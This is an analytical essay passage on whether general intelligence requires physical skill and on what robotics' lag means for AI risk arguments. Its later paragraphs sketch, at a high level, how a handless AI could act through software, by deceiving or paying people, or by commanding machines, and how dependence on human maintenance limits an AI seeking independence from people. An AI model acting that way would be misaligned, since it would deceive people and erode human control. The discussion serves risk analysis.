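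Chen and his colleagues argued that a system can be generally intelligent without a body. People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, they said, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story objected that because they had defined general intelligence by what people can do, they could not dismiss a human ability such as motor control as an "anthropocentric bias". Another reader, Will Conner, noted that the alien might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

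Hawking's case also differs from a robot's because his disease destroyed the nerve cells that drive the muscles, whereas the arms in RoboDojo work well when a person operates them. When the model fails with those arms, it fails because it lacks skill, so better motors alone won't help. This undermines the reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for leaving physical tasks out. With the hardware held constant, a test of manipulation measures the controller, which is the robot's equivalent of a mind.

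The sceptic's best reply is that AI will unsurprisingly look general if researchers leave out the tasks it does worst. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) calls the exclusion of physical tasks puzzling, because they seem no harder to define and score than other tasks, and argues that "privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice". It is reasonable to ask why a definition of general intelligence should cover an accountant's work but not a plumber's.

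Leaving physical skill out of the definition of AGI is defensible as long as people state the exclusion openly. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term in the 2000s for machines that can do the *cognitive* tasks people typically do, long before anyone knew that language models would advance faster than robots, so the exclusion was not invented to excuse today's robots. The remaining tasks are still hard for AI. In 2025, GPT-5 scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which required no physical skill, and it scored zero for storing long-term memories.

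This answer supports only the claim that AI is general at work a person could do through a computer. It doesn't show that AI can do whatever people can, so the sceptic is right that AI is less general than people. But AI's lag in physical skill doesn't show that its other abilities are narrow, and it gives no reason to expect the gap to last.

### What this means for arguments about risk

An AI without general intelligence could still be very dangerous. A system that could only break into computers would be extremely narrow, but it could cause great harm. Kelly's and Chollet's essays can seem to imply otherwise because both were arguing against predictions of superhuman AI. Princeton CITP points out that a superintelligence doesn't have to be human-like or unlimited, because "it only needs to outperform us".

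Chollet also mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, answered that this describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison shows how much power intelligence can bring, but people also needed hands to build the things that would seem supernatural to a chimpanzee.

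An AI without hands can still send messages, move money and change records through software. It can also get physical work done by paying, persuading or deceiving people, or by operating machines that already take commands from a computer, such as vehicles, factory equipment and laboratory robots. These machines can do damage without a humanoid robot's dexterity. Weak physical skill therefore offers little protection against fraud, cyberattacks, or advice to someone who wants to build a weapon.

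Weak physical skill offers more protection against an AI that tries to manage without people altogether. Data centres need technicians to replace failed parts, and their chips and electricity depend on mines, factories and power stations run by people. An AI that drove those workers away would eventually stop running. This dependence gives people some control if they notice the danger and can act together, but it would weaken as robots learned to do the maintenance.

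Arvind Narayanan, who criticises Moravec's paradox in *AI as Normal Technology*, warns against assuming that robots will stay clumsy. Because robotics is hard, people say it won't advance overnight and its effects on jobs and safety can wait. He calls this "false comfort" because people once thought the same about computer vision. His warning doesn't depend on expecting AGI, since he doubts that AI will soon have superhuman reasoning.

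He also argues that even breakthrough technologies spread slowly, which gives society time to react, though society often wastes it. With robots, the delay would come partly from manufacturing. A new model could make existing robots much more capable within days, but companies would still have to build enough suitable robots to replace the people who keep a power grid or a chip factory running.
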